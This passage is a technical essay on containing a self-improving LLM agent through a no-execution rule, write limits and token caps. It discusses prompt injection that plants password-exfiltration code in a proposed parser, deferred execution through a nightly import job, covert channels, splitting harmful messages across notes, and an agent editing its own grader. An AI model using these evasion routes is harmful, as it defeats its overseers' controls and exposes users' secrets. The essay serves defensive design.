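# Containing a self-improving LLM agent with static-analysis tools, file-write limits and token caps

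## The agent, its three limits and what they are meant to prevent

A self-improving LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks and changes its own prompts, notes, tools or code so that later runs go better. The model itself doesn't change. Because the agent's edits steer later runs, a bad one can do lasting damage. One cautious design therefore puts three limits on the agent. It may analyse code but never run it, save text only in permitted places, and use only a limited number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) in each call to the model.

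No published system appears to combine all three limits. Some research agents work under one or two, and commercial coding agents have similar settings. Anyone judging the combined design therefore has to reason from theory and these partial cases.

### Tokens, model calls and tool calls

A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI estimates that a token in its GPT models averages about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, and Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters for Claude models. Both figures are rough, and the count varies with language and capitalization. At OpenAI's rate, 4,000 tokens are about 3,000 words of English prose.

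In a model call, a program sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model generates a reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into a sequence of integers, called tokens, each standing for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens that the prompt and reply can contain together in a single call. The model retains nothing between calls, so an agent appears to remember what it did a minute ago only because a program sends the earlier exchange again with the new material.

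Text alone can't change files, so developers give agents tools. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments, such as a file to open. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never carries out the request itself. The developer's program does that, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until a reply contains no more requests. Anthropic's servers run a few tools instead, including web search and code execution. So if a developer bans running code but leaves the code-execution tool on, the agent can still run code on Anthropic's servers.

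The runtime is the program that calls the model, carries out tool calls and enforces limits. By definition, the agent cannot change it. The scaffold is everything else around the model, namely the prompts, tools, memory and control code that a developer may let the agent edit. Many writers call the runtime and scaffold together a "harness", and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts all of it as scaffold. The paper represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold has four parts: prompts *p*, memory *m*, tools *T* and further control logic *g*. Because *g* includes safety constraints, the agent might be able to edit its own limits under this definition. The cautious design therefore needs to divide *g* and keep the constraints in the runtime.

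### Improvement without new weights

Developers can improve a model by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights by training it further on additional data. Some self-improving systems also do this; *SIA* (2026) describes one that updates both the weights and the scaffold. The agent considered here changes only its scaffold and its saved text (the notes, prompts, skills or code that it stores and a later run may read).

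Ren and colleagues express this kind of improvement as an update rule, which in simplified notation reads

Σ(*t*+1) = *U*(Σ(1), …, Σ(*t*); *E*(*t*)), with θ(*t*+1) = θ(*t*).

Here *E*(*t*) is whatever the agent learns from running in its current form, such as task outcomes, criticism of its own work and proposed edits. The operator *U* turns that signal into a lasting change to the scaffold, and may draw on earlier versions of the scaffold to do so. The second equation means that the weights stay fixed. Ren and colleagues count only lasting changes as self-improvement, which excludes the plans and partial results that an agent builds up during a task and normally discards when the task ends.

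Suppose an agent repeatedly misreads a project's configuration files. It notices the pattern while reviewing records of earlier runs and saves a note explaining how the files are laid out. The runtime adds that note to the prompt for the next run. The model's weights stay the same, but the new input leads to a different and, with luck, better result. The runtime would add a misleading note to the prompt in the same way.

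### A running example

The example throughout is an imaginary agent that can read its own repository, which holds its prompts, tools and control code. It may call a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of source code and reports syntax errors; a type-checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind, such as a word where a function needs a number; and a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy patterns. It may save files only in a folder named "proposals". It may write at most 4,000 tokens per model call and make at most 50 calls per run.

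Later runs can read the proposals folder, so a note in it can influence the agent straight away. Proposed code, however, does not affect the working scaffold until a person, or a program a person has set up, copies it in.

### Who or what enforces a limit

A developer can state a limit in the prompt, build it into the runtime, or hand it to the operating system.

An instruction in the prompt such as "do not run any code" works only if the model follows it. According to *Configure permissions*, part of Anthropic's manual for its coding agent Claude Code, prompt instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. They can still be useful, because an agent that has been told its limits wastes fewer calls on requests that the runtime will refuse.

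The runtime can block a request whatever the model's reasons for making it. The simplest way is to offer no tool for the forbidden act. A more permissive runtime offers a general tool, such as a shell, and checks each command against a list of rules, which is harder to get right. Anthropic warns that a rule meant to confine a download command to one website will fail to match harmless rewordings, such as a command with an extra space or one that reaches the permitted site through a redirect from another address.

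The operating system can enforce limits at a lower level, on the processes themselves. It can block a process from writing to a folder or opening a network connection, regardless of what led to the attempt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and any process that a restricted command starts inherits the restrictions. Coverage still depends on which processes the developer restricts. In Codex, Bolin notes, the operating-system restrictions apply to the built-in shell tool, while third-party tools have to provide their own safeguards.

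Permission systems also determine when an agent must stop and ask a person, which teaching slides from UT Austin treat as a separate question from what the agent can access. The agent in the running example works within its limits without ever having to ask, and people exercise judgement only if they review its proposals.

### The three limits

The no-execution rule permits static analysis, which examines code without running it. The agent may open, search, parse, type-check and lint code, but it may not run a test, start a script, type a shell command or use a provider's code-execution tool. By contrast, the agent described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) and the Darwin Gödel Machine both run code while improving themselves. The rule is also stricter than Claude Code's "plan" mode, in which the agent does not edit source files but may still run read-only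 shell commands. A type-checker is itself a running program, but the rule applies to the code being examined, and the runtime chooses which analysers to start.

In the running example, the runtime enforces the rule by giving the agent the three analysers and no shell. The operating system can back this up by preventing the analysers from starting other programs. Neither mechanism stops a maintainer from copying a proposed script into the working code and running it, and the agent would have broken no rule. This is called deferred execution, where a person or another program runs something that the agent could only save.

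A write limit can restrict where the agent saves files, what kind it saves, and how much it writes. The example restricts only the location, so the agent may save any kind of file in the proposals folder, and no rule caps the folder's size across runs. The agent can read the rest of the repository, including the prompts and control code now in use, but cannot write to it.

The runtime can enforce the write limit inside the save tool by checking each file's destination. It must check where the path actually leads, because a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) in the permitted folder could redirect the write elsewhere. Claude Code applies a permission only if both the link and its target fall within it. This kind of check is enough only while the save tool is the agent's sole means of writing. Anthropic cautions that its file rules do not cover a script that opens files by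 itself, and recommends operating-system enforcement for that case. A write limit enforced in the save tool therefore depends on the rule against executing programs. Defaults in current products are also much looser than the example. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write to the whole working directory and to a temporary one. If an agent were started in its own repository, the working directory would include its scaffold.

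The per-call cap limits how many tokens the model may read, write or both in one call. In the example, it limits only writing, to 4,000 tokens. This covers everything the model generates, including tool requests and, in models that reason before answering, hidden reasoning. Reading has no separate cap, so one call can take in as much of the repository as fits in the context window.

The runtime sends the cap with each call, and the provider's server stops the model when it reaches the cap. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the server then returns a truncated reply with a marker giving the token limit as the reason. The reply may include an incomplete tool request, which the runtime can't execute. The runtime can drop the fragment, ask the model to continue in a new call, or repeat the call with a higher cap. Anthropic recommends the last option when the limit has cut off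 a tool request. Raising the cap every time the model reaches it would defeat its purpose, so the runtime in the running example never raises it and counts every continuation as one of the 50 calls.

A total budget, by contrast, is the most tokens or money that a whole run, or a set of runs, may use. The example has one for the tokens the model writes, 50 calls × 4,000 tokens = 200,000 tokens per run, but only because the runtime limits the number of calls as well as the tokens in each. Token limits can also be advisory. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running countdown for an entire task, so that it can pace its work and finish properly. The model may exceed this budget, and the enforced limit is still the cap on each call.

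### Five harms

Each limit answers one or more of the following harms.

| Harm | What it would look like in the running example | Limit aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Running harmful code | The agent writes a "clean-up" script and starts it, and the script deletes the repository | No-execution rule |
| Altering its own grader or limits | The agent edits the script that scores its runs, or the file that sets the 4,000-token cap | Write limit, supported by the no-execution rule |
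| Sending data out | A command uploads passwords from a configuration file to an outside address | No-execution rule, provided that no other tool reaches the network |
| Using up money or storage | The agent calls the model all night, or fills a disk with drafts | Per-call cap with a count of calls; write limit for storage |
| Leaving instructions that misdirect later runs | A saved note tells later runs to ignore the type-checker's warnings | Write limit, in part |

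Any of these five outcomes can occur without a hostile model. An agent can delete a repository by mistake, or it may edit the grader because that is the shortest way to raise its score. An outsider can also cause any of the five through prompt injection, which means planting text that the model reads and treats as instructions, such as a comment in a borrowed source file.

"Sending data out" here means sending it to anyone other than the company that hosts the model, which already receives every prompt. The last row includes the words "in part" because the agent is designed to improve by leaving text for later runs, so a write limit that blocked every misleading note would also block the useful ones. Restricting where the agent can write can keep a bad note out of the working prompts, but it doesn't affect whether the note is true.

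### The place of a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that restricts what a program inside it can reach. The three limits can complement a sandbox but do not replace one. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as protection after a prompt injection has succeeded, since the hijacked agent still cannot steal the user's login keys or contact an attacker's server. The three limits leave a similar gap. The type-checker in the running example is an ordinary program that processes files the agent wrote. If a flaw in it let a crafted file take control, the save tool's check on destinations would not help, but a sandbox with no network access and a read-only copy of the repository would still confine the damage. A sandbox also leaves gaps, because it does not check the content of a note in a folder where writing is permitted and, unless it blocks all access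 to the model, does not stop an agent from running up a bill through repeated calls.

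## Theory: reading and writing without running code

The no-execution rule and the write limit control what the agent does during its run. Some of the five harms can also arise afterwards, when a person or another program uses a file the agent saved. The table covers the two periods separately and omits the per-call cap. Its entries hold only if the runtime enforces the rule and the write limit correctly and the analysers never execute the code they examine, although some real analysers do.

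| Harm | During the agent's run | Once the agent has saved a file |
|---|---|---|
| Running harmful code | Closed, because the agent has no tool that starts a program of its choice | Delayed until a person or another program runs the file |
| Altering its own grader or limits | Closed, because both lie outside the proposals folder | Delayed until someone merges a proposed change to them |
| Sending data out | Closed if no tool reaches the network | Delayed until saved code runs with network access; open if outsiders can read the folder |
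| Using up money or storage | Open, because neither limit counts calls or caps the folder's size | Open, because drafts pile up from run to run |
| Leaving instructions that misdirect later runs | Open, because the agent may save any note in the folder | Delayed only until a later run reads the note |

The two limits protect best against harmful code and tampering with the grader, because a script the agent proposes has no effect until someone else runs or merges it. But the agent can still read the current scoring script and save a note on how to score well without doing the work.

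Whether data can leak depends partly on where the proposals folder is sent. The agent can read a configuration file and copy the passwords in it into a proposal. If a maintainer's version-control software then uploads the folder to a public site, the passwords become public even though the agent ran no code. *Help! My coding agent can run code*, a post by a developer of the coding agent Posit Assistant, recommends blocking an agent's file tools from files whose names start with a dot, because developers often store keys and passwords in them. The running example has no such rule.

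Misleading notes need no outside help at all, and how much they change later behaviour is a matter for experiment.

### Deferred execution

The no-execution rule stops the agent from running files itself, but the agent can still write files that other programs run. If another program runs whatever it finds in the proposals folder, the agent can get code run later by writing it there. That code runs with the other program's privileges, which may be much broader than the agent's. Plain text poses the same problem if a person or program follows it as instructions.

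A little notation makes the point exact. Let *P*(*x*) be the set of acts that a person or program *x* can carry out, and let *R* contain everyone and everything that runs or obeys files the agent can write. If a member of *R* writes files that others run in turn, *R* includes them too. Whatever the agent can eventually bring about then lies within

*P*(agent) ∪ ⋃ *P*(*r*), taken over every *r* in *R*.

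The no-execution rule reduces only the agent's own powers, *P*(agent). The write limit can shrink the set of readers, *R*, but only if few programs use the permitted folder. *R* also includes later runs of the agent, because they read its notes. These runs have the same powers as the present one, so a misleading note can misdirect those powers but not add to them.

Suppose the agent saves a new version of its parser that handles some syntax the old one rejected. A prompt injection has also led the agent to add a few lines that read the configuration file as the parser loads and send the passwords in it to an outside address.

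If nobody runs the parser, it is just text and cannot send the passwords anywhere. It takes up space, and a later run that reads it may copy the bad lines into another proposal, but a maintainer can undo all of this by deleting a few files.

If a human reviewer misses those lines and merges the file, the changed parser becomes the working parser, which the agent may call at any time. Every later request to parse a file then runs code that the agent wrote, without further review, even though the runtime still enforces the no-execution rule. If the developer has used the operating system to deny the analysers network access, that restriction will still stop the code from sending the passwords out.

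Code may also run before its review is finished. Many software projects automatically run the test suite on each proposed change as soon as it arrives, which may be before a reviewer opens it. Reviewers may run the parser themselves to see whether it works.

The third possibility is a nightly job that imports the file, perhaps while searching the whole repository, including the proposals folder, to list its tools. In Python and some other languages, importing a file executes its top-level statements, so the job runs the harmful lines even though it needs only the names of some functions. This happens in less than a day, without anyone having seen the code. If the job's account can open network connections, the code sends the passwords out that night.

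Delaying execution does have some value. The Posit developer's post defines a dangerous operation as one that is expensive, slow or impossible to undo, and it treats writing inside the working directory as safe if the project uses Git, a version-control system that can restore earlier versions. That is reasonable for a file that nobody has run. But once the nightly job has sent out the passwords, restoring the old parser doesn't bring them back, and the maintainers have to change every one. The no-execution rule therefore gives them time while a mistake is still easy to correct, provided that somebody checks the code before it runs.

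### Least privilege and the confinement problem

Computer scientists worked out much of this reasoning for untrusted programs in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles*, a set of computer security lecture slides. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error.

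The no-execution rule applies least privilege to the agent. Because of deferred execution, the maintainers must also apply least privilege to the nightly job. A job that only lists function names does not need a network connection, and without one the changed parser could not have sent anything out.

Three of the other principles also apply to the design. One is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Giving the agent three named analysers follows this principle, whereas giving it a shell and a list of forbidden commands does not. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so someone soon complains, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

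Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock, held by different people or programs, so that a single accident or deception can't open it. If an agent proposes changes and a person merges them, each holds one key, but a nightly job that imports every proposal gives the agent both. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, and Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism towards designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the agent can overwrite a file after a reviewer approves it but before someone merges it, the merged file may differ from the approved one, so the merge should use the exact version that the reviewer read.

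In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks the narrower question of how a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data can prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. He notes that the program could write the data to a file that its owner collects later, send the owner a message, encode the data in its bill, or vary its use of the computer so that another program can detect the pattern in the machine's performance. He sorts these into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

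Lampson starts by requiring that a confined program have no memory, so that it can't carry information from one call to the next. A self-improving agent cannot meet this condition, because it improves by carrying information from one run to the next. His definition of storage channels includes those that another program reads "at some later time", which covers the proposals folder, a channel the agent's designers want to keep open.

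Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program would be safe but impractical, so Lampson proposes a rule of transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that program too. Lampson was writing about data leaks and didn't discuss deferred execution, but his rule extends to it naturally. A program that runs the agent's files needs restrictions at least as tight as the agent's, unless there is good reason to trust those files.

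Some leakage would remain. In the running example, the agent may write up to 200,000 tokens per run, so a bill that shows only the total could take any of 200,001 values and carry at most log₂ 200,001 ≈ 17.6 bits. A random eight-character password drawn from the 94 printable keyboard characters contains about 52.4 bits, so three bills could in principle leak it. In practice, a model can't control the length of its output nearly that precisely. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would reduce this channel to "a few bits or tens of bits". Where closing a covert channel is impractical, he suggests limiting its capacity. The proposals folder can carry far more information here, so it deserves attention first.

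### The human reader as a channel

A person who reviews proposals is also a route from the agent to the outside world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), examined an extreme version of this arrangement, the Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design when the system is more intelligent than people. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) points out that the people who read the answers remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, and may come to depend on the system.

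In the running example, a proposal answers the question of what to change next, and it has effects because somebody acts on it. The agent usually writes both the change and its description. If a planted comment has misled the agent, the description may be wrong in the same way as the code, so a reviewer who reads only the description has checked very little. A tired reviewer may miss the error in a long proposal even if the model is no cleverer than they are.

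Frequent approval requests make the problem worse. The Posit developer argues that they quickly become "security theatre", because 99.9% of requests are safe (an illustrative figure, not a measured one) and people learn to click "yes" without reading. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drift at a Brazilian company, where developers began by approving every file edit and shell command, then moved to an autonomous mode as their confidence grew. Pinto and colleagues regard this as a healthy way of building trust, and it may well be. But a design that relies on review as its second key tends to lose that review as users gain confidence. Reviewing a batch of proposals once a day should wear people down less than approving each action, although neither source tests this.

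Armstrong nevertheless judges Oracle AIs strictly safer than general ones. By the same reasoning, an agent that can't run code is safer than one that can, since either could write misleading proposals. But this holds only if people take equal care with both. A team that relaxes its reviews because the agent can't run anything may lose some of the added safety.

### What no static analyser can decide

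If people are unreliable reviewers, a maintainer could have an analyser read each edit instead, but no analyser can correctly determine whether every possible edit is harmless. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a question is about what a program does when it runs, and the answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, then no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

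No analyser can always tell whether an edit will ever delete the repository. Suppose one could. Take any program *Q* that deletes nothing itself, and write an edit that runs *Q* and then deletes the repository. This edit deletes the repository if and only if *Q* finishes, so the analyser could also tell whether *Q* finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

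The theorem concerns a program's behaviour, so questions about its text remain easy. For example, a tool can always determine whether a file contains the word "delete". The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so questions about behaviour are answerable in principle, but there are far too many states to search. Putting a time limit on the code also makes these questions answerable, but the obvious method is to run the code until the time is up, which the no-execution rule forbids.

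Static analysis is still useful, because Rice's theorem rules out only an analyser that always answers and is always right. A practical analyser can reject any edit that it can't prove safe. It will then reject some harmless edits, which the agent has to rewrite or abandon. Many type-checkers work this way. If a function should return a number but contains a branch that returns a word, a strict checker rejects it even when the program could never reach that branch. Other tools make the opposite error. A linter that flags known suspicious patterns will miss unfamiliar ones, but it takes little compute and catches common mistakes.

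Even predicting every effect of a command would not always show whether it is harmful, because harm often depends on what people wanted. The Posit developer gives the example of a "force push", a Git command that overwrites a shared history. It is dangerous when colleagues are working on the same copy, but reasonable when the user has explicitly asked for it. Similarly, a script that deletes old logs may be what one maintainer needs but destroy another's only evidence of a break-in.

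### Checking code before it runs

An agent might not need a no-execution rule if a compiler checked each piece of code first, even approximately, and the agent ran only what passed. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea at EPFL.

A developer using LACUNA writes an ordinary Scala program and leaves gaps of the form `agent[T](task)`. The `task` is an instruction in plain language, and `T` is the type of result the program needs there, such as a whole number or a list of names. When the running program reaches a gap, the model writes Scala code to fill it. The compiler checks this code as if the developer had typed it there. If the code passes, it runs immediately. Otherwise, the runtime sends the compiler's error messages back to the model, which tries again up to a set number of times.

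LACUNA's compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, a variable holds a balance of 100, and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model's code subtracts 50 but returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. In a language that finds such errors only during execution, the subtraction would happen before the error was found.

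An optional layer controls what the code may reach, using an experimental Scala feature called capture checking. Code can open a file or a network connection only if it holds a capability, a value that authorises that act. The compiler records in each value's type every capability that the value *might* use. This is a cautious approximation of the kind that Rice's theorem allows.

One of LACUNA's examples comes close to deferred execution. Inside a block that grants file access, the model may read a file and return its text, but the compiler rejects code that returns a function for reading files later, because the function would carry the permission out of the block. The returned text can still contain code, and LACUNA's check doesn't cover an outside program that later runs that code.

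Zhao and colleagues tested the capability layer with prompt injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. Across four task areas and two models, 8 of 1,898 attacks (about 0.4%) achieved the attacker's goal. Two other protective systems, CaMeL and TACIT, each let through one attack in the same number of trials. The comparison includes no unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks the compiler's checks stopped. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining risk to the permissions a developer grants. If a task legitimately requires sending messages, an attacker who misleads the model can make it send the wrong message.

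The checks also had drawbacks. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, LACUNA with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, while a conventional tool-calling agent with the same model solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as on par, which understates the 14-point gap. With a weaker model, the compiler rejected 3.2% of the code written for retail tasks and 89% of that written for telecom tasks. The rejected code did no harm, but most turns in the telecom conversations made no progress.

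For the running example, the most important limitation is the one Zhao and colleagues title "Well-typed is not correct". A changed parser can have all the right types and still silently skip half the files. LACUNA allows a form of self-improvement in which the model defines a new function with the same name and signature as an old one, and later calls use the new one. The compiler checks that the new function fits where the old one did. Zhao and colleagues rely on human review or tests to check whether the new function works better, and an agent under the no-execution rule can't run tests.

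The guarantees also depend on the language. Scala code can bypass capture checking by looking up parts of the program by name as it runs, or by starting an external process, unless the developer turns on a "safe mode" that forbids both. The type system does not prevent endless loops, so LACUNA needs separate budgets for them. Most agent frameworks use Python, which lacks the static guarantees the design relies on.

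LACUNA therefore doesn't make the no-execution rule redundant, but it does suggest when to check code. The analysers in the running example check a proposal against the repository when the agent saves it, but other files may change before the nightly job imports it. LACUNA's compiler checks the code immediately before it runs, in the context where it will run. A maintainer who must keep the nightly job could make it repeat the type-check just before each import, and could give it only the permissions it needs.

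### Safety as a property of the whole set of tools

CodeGen, the agent that Pinto and colleagues describe, could edit files and run shell commands on developers' machines. The team found that blocking direct file deletion achieved little while the shell remained unrestricted, because a shell command could delete the same file. They concluded that safety is a "system-level property" and that a restriction on one tool must cover every other tool with the same effect. They report their experience without counting how often the agent got around a restriction this way, but one unrestricted tool is enough to make it possible. The Posit developer makes the same point about a tool that runs R code. R can start shell commands and the shell can start R, so the two tools are equally dangerous.

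The running example does well by this standard because none of its tools can start a program of the agent's choosing and only one can write. However, these limits make the agent less useful. The Posit developer reports that agents handle many narrow tools poorly and usually work better with a few general ones, especially tools that run code.

Pinto and colleagues focused on the tools listed for the model. Because execution can be deferred, the list must also include programs unknown to the agent, such as the nightly job and the service that tests proposed changes. The safeguards that CodeGen's team considers effective include static analysis, test requirements and automatic checks when a change is committed to Git. The last two run programs, and testing a proposed change runs the agent's code.

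Making a complete list is hard. Saltzer and Schroeder attribute the difficulty of computer security to its negative goal, since a designer has to prevent every unauthorised act and can't prove this by showing that the authorised ones work. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is a way to avoid relying on the list. The maintainers can keep the proposals folder outside every directory from which programs load code, and have the operating system deny access to all accounts except the agent's and the reviewer's. A nightly job added next year will then fail to read the folder, so its author will have to ask why.

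## Theory: what a cap on tokens per call bounds

Neither the no-execution rule nor the write limit stops the agent from running up high costs, so the cautious design relies on the per-call cap for that. The cap also limits how much text the model can produce in one call and how long it can reason before answering, so it might reduce other harms. But it applies only to single calls, and the total cost, text and reasoning also depend on how many calls the agent makes and whether one call can build on another.

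### The cost of a run

Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher price for those it writes (output). Let *p* be the price of an input token and *q* the price of an output token. If call *k* reads *I*(*k*) tokens and writes *O*(*k*), a run of *n* calls costs

*p* · [*I*(1) + … + *I*(*n*)] + *q* · [*O*(1) + … + *O*(*n*)].

The cap in the running example keeps every *O*(*k*) at or below 4,000. Input grows during the run, because the runtime sends the whole conversation again with each call. Suppose the first call reads *B* tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and notes, and every call adds *a* tokens to the conversation. Call *k* then reads *B* + *a*(*k* − 1) tokens. Since 0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2, all *n* calls together read

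*nB* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

In the running example, *B* = 5,000 and *a* = 6,000, which allows for the 4,000 tokens the model may write and 2,000 tokens of tool results. Over fifty calls, the model reads 250,000 + 7,350,000 = 7.6 million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Input therefore costs $30.40 and output at most $4.00, so a cap on output alone directly limits about 12% of the bill.

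The output cap indirectly affects input, because what the model writes in one call becomes input to the next. Lowering the cap to 1,000 tokens would reduce *a* to 3,000 and the cost of input to $15.70. But the cap doesn't limit tool results. If the agent opens a 100,000-token file during its first call, the runtime sends that file with each of the other 49 calls, which adds $19.60.

The number of calls matters most, because the formula contains its square. With 100 calls instead of 50, input would cost $120.80, almost four times as much. Kumar and Pandey (2026) found a consistent pattern in *TurnCost*, where they recomputed the cost of 600 published coding runs from two scaffolds and two models. The number of turns, each a model call and the tool use that follows it, explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. Part of this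 relationship follows from the formula, and Kumar and Pandey do not claim that the agents could have succeeded in fewer turns. The median tool result had 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the scaffold and model, so the 2,000 in the running example is pessimistic. The example's 50 calls make a short run, since the median runs had between 60 and 134 turns.

A developer can't rely on an estimate of *n* either. Chen and Shi, who work for Paritok, a maker of compression software for agents, report in *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) that the same task with the same settings took from 7 to 18 turns. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found that token use varied widely, which makes the cost of a coding task hard to predict. The runtime therefore has to enforce a maximum number of calls.

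### Capping input, and what caching changes

A developer can also cap what each call reads. In the example, the first three calls read 5,000, 11,000 and 17,000 tokens, which is below a cap of 20,000 input tokens. The runtime has to drop or summarise part of the conversation before each of the other 47 calls. The whole run then reads 973,000 tokens, and input costs $3.89 instead of $30.40. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the general rule: if no call reads more than *W* tokens, *n* calls read at most *nW*, so the total grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than its square. The agent loses whatever the runtime drops, and it may need extra calls to reopen a file.

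These figures assume that the provider charges full price for text it has already processed. Many providers discount this text through prompt caching. As Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains, the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt starts with exactly the same text. For Opus 5.5, storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $5, and reading them back costs $0.20. In the running example, storing 299,000 tokens would cost $1.50 and reading back 7,301,000 tokens would cost $1.46, for a total input cost of $2.96. Output, at up to $4.00, would then be the larger part of the bill.

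| Cost of input for 50 calls | No caching | Every call finds the stored text | Every call pays to store text and finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input cap | $30.40 | $2.96 | $38.00 |
| Input cap of 20,000 tokens | $3.89 | $2.96 | Under $5.00 |

When caching works, the input cap saves nothing in this example. Suppose the runtime keeps the first 5,000 tokens of the prompt and drops the oldest text after them. Everything after the gap has moved, so it no longer matches the stored version. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of methods for shortening an agent's context, also treats all tokens from the first removed message onwards as new when it counts cost. In the example, the provider charges full price for 15,000 tokens on each of 47 calls, and by coincidence the total again comes to $2.96. A runtime that trimmed the conversation less often, in larger pieces, would get more use out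 of the cache.

However, a developer can't treat the caching discount as a limit. Anthropic's standard cache expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, so a slow type-check or a pause for human approval can outlast it. Changing a tool's description invalidates the whole cache. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, changing the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each request, forces the provider to process the entire request again. An agent that could edit its own prompts or tools during a run might lose the discount repeatedly. The running example avoids this because its proposals take effect only after someone merges them.

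Kumar and Pandey's simulation suggests that the cache discount usually applies. With near-ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and ignoring the discount overstated the cost of runs by a factor of about seven. The input cap is still useful because it keeps the worst-case cost under $5.00 when the cache fails.

### How much information one reply can carry

A cap on output also limits how much information the model can send out or leave for later runs. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A reply of 4,000 tokens can carry at most about 66,400 bits, or 8.3 kB, and 50 replies about 415 kB. Real replies carry much less, because ordinary prose and code are predictable.

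The cap therefore limits the capacity of a channel that the designer cannot close, as Lampson recommended. But 8.3 kB can still hold many short secrets. A random eight-character password takes at most nine tokens if the model writes each character separately and adds a space, so one reply could list more than 400 passwords.

The calculation also assumes that every saved byte comes from the model's own output. This holds in the running example because the save tool stores only text the model has written. If the runtime also had a tool for copying files, a 30-token request could copy a whole database into the proposals folder. The output cap would allow the request, and anyone who could read the folder would get the database.

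Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, show how small a channel must be for its size alone to give much protection. They assume an Oracle AI of arbitrarily high intelligence that will escape if any available answer lets it. Their low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list of answers its operators believe are safe. In the most extreme version, it answers one question with "yes" or "no", a single bit. For more general answers, they suggest estimating the size *K* of the smallest message that could do harm and allowing only shorter ones.

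For a coding agent, *K* is tiny. The Unix command `rm -rf *`, which deletes almost everything in the current folder, is eight characters long, or at most about 53 bits. A useful proposal for changing a parser needs far more bits. A developer could apply the idea to narrower decisions, such as letting the agent choose one of 32 approved parser settings. That choice carries five bits and contains no free text that could hide a command.

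Even then, small answers can add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider operators who trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half of the answer before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two Oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, even if each half is safe alone. In the coding example, eleven choices, each among 32 settings, carry 55 bits, enough to encode an eight-character password for an outsider who could see the choices.

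Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the Oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing by preparing for later ones. The self-improving agent cannot meet this condition or Lampson's ban on memory. Today's agents are much weaker than the paper's Oracle, and the running example doesn't assume that the model is trying to escape. But a prompt injection could spread a harmful instruction over several notes that each look harmless to a reviewer.

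### How much reasoning fits into one call

There is some theoretical support for the idea that a short reply leaves the model no room to work out an elaborate plan. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, neural networks that run a fixed number of layers of processing for each token they generate. If a problem needs more successive steps than that, the model has to spread them over several tokens. This intermediate text, called a chain of thought, counts toward the per-call cap on output.

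*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what a transformer can solve when the number of intermediate tokens depends on the input length, *n*.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
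| About *n* | At least every problem that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) can solve |
| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by such a power |

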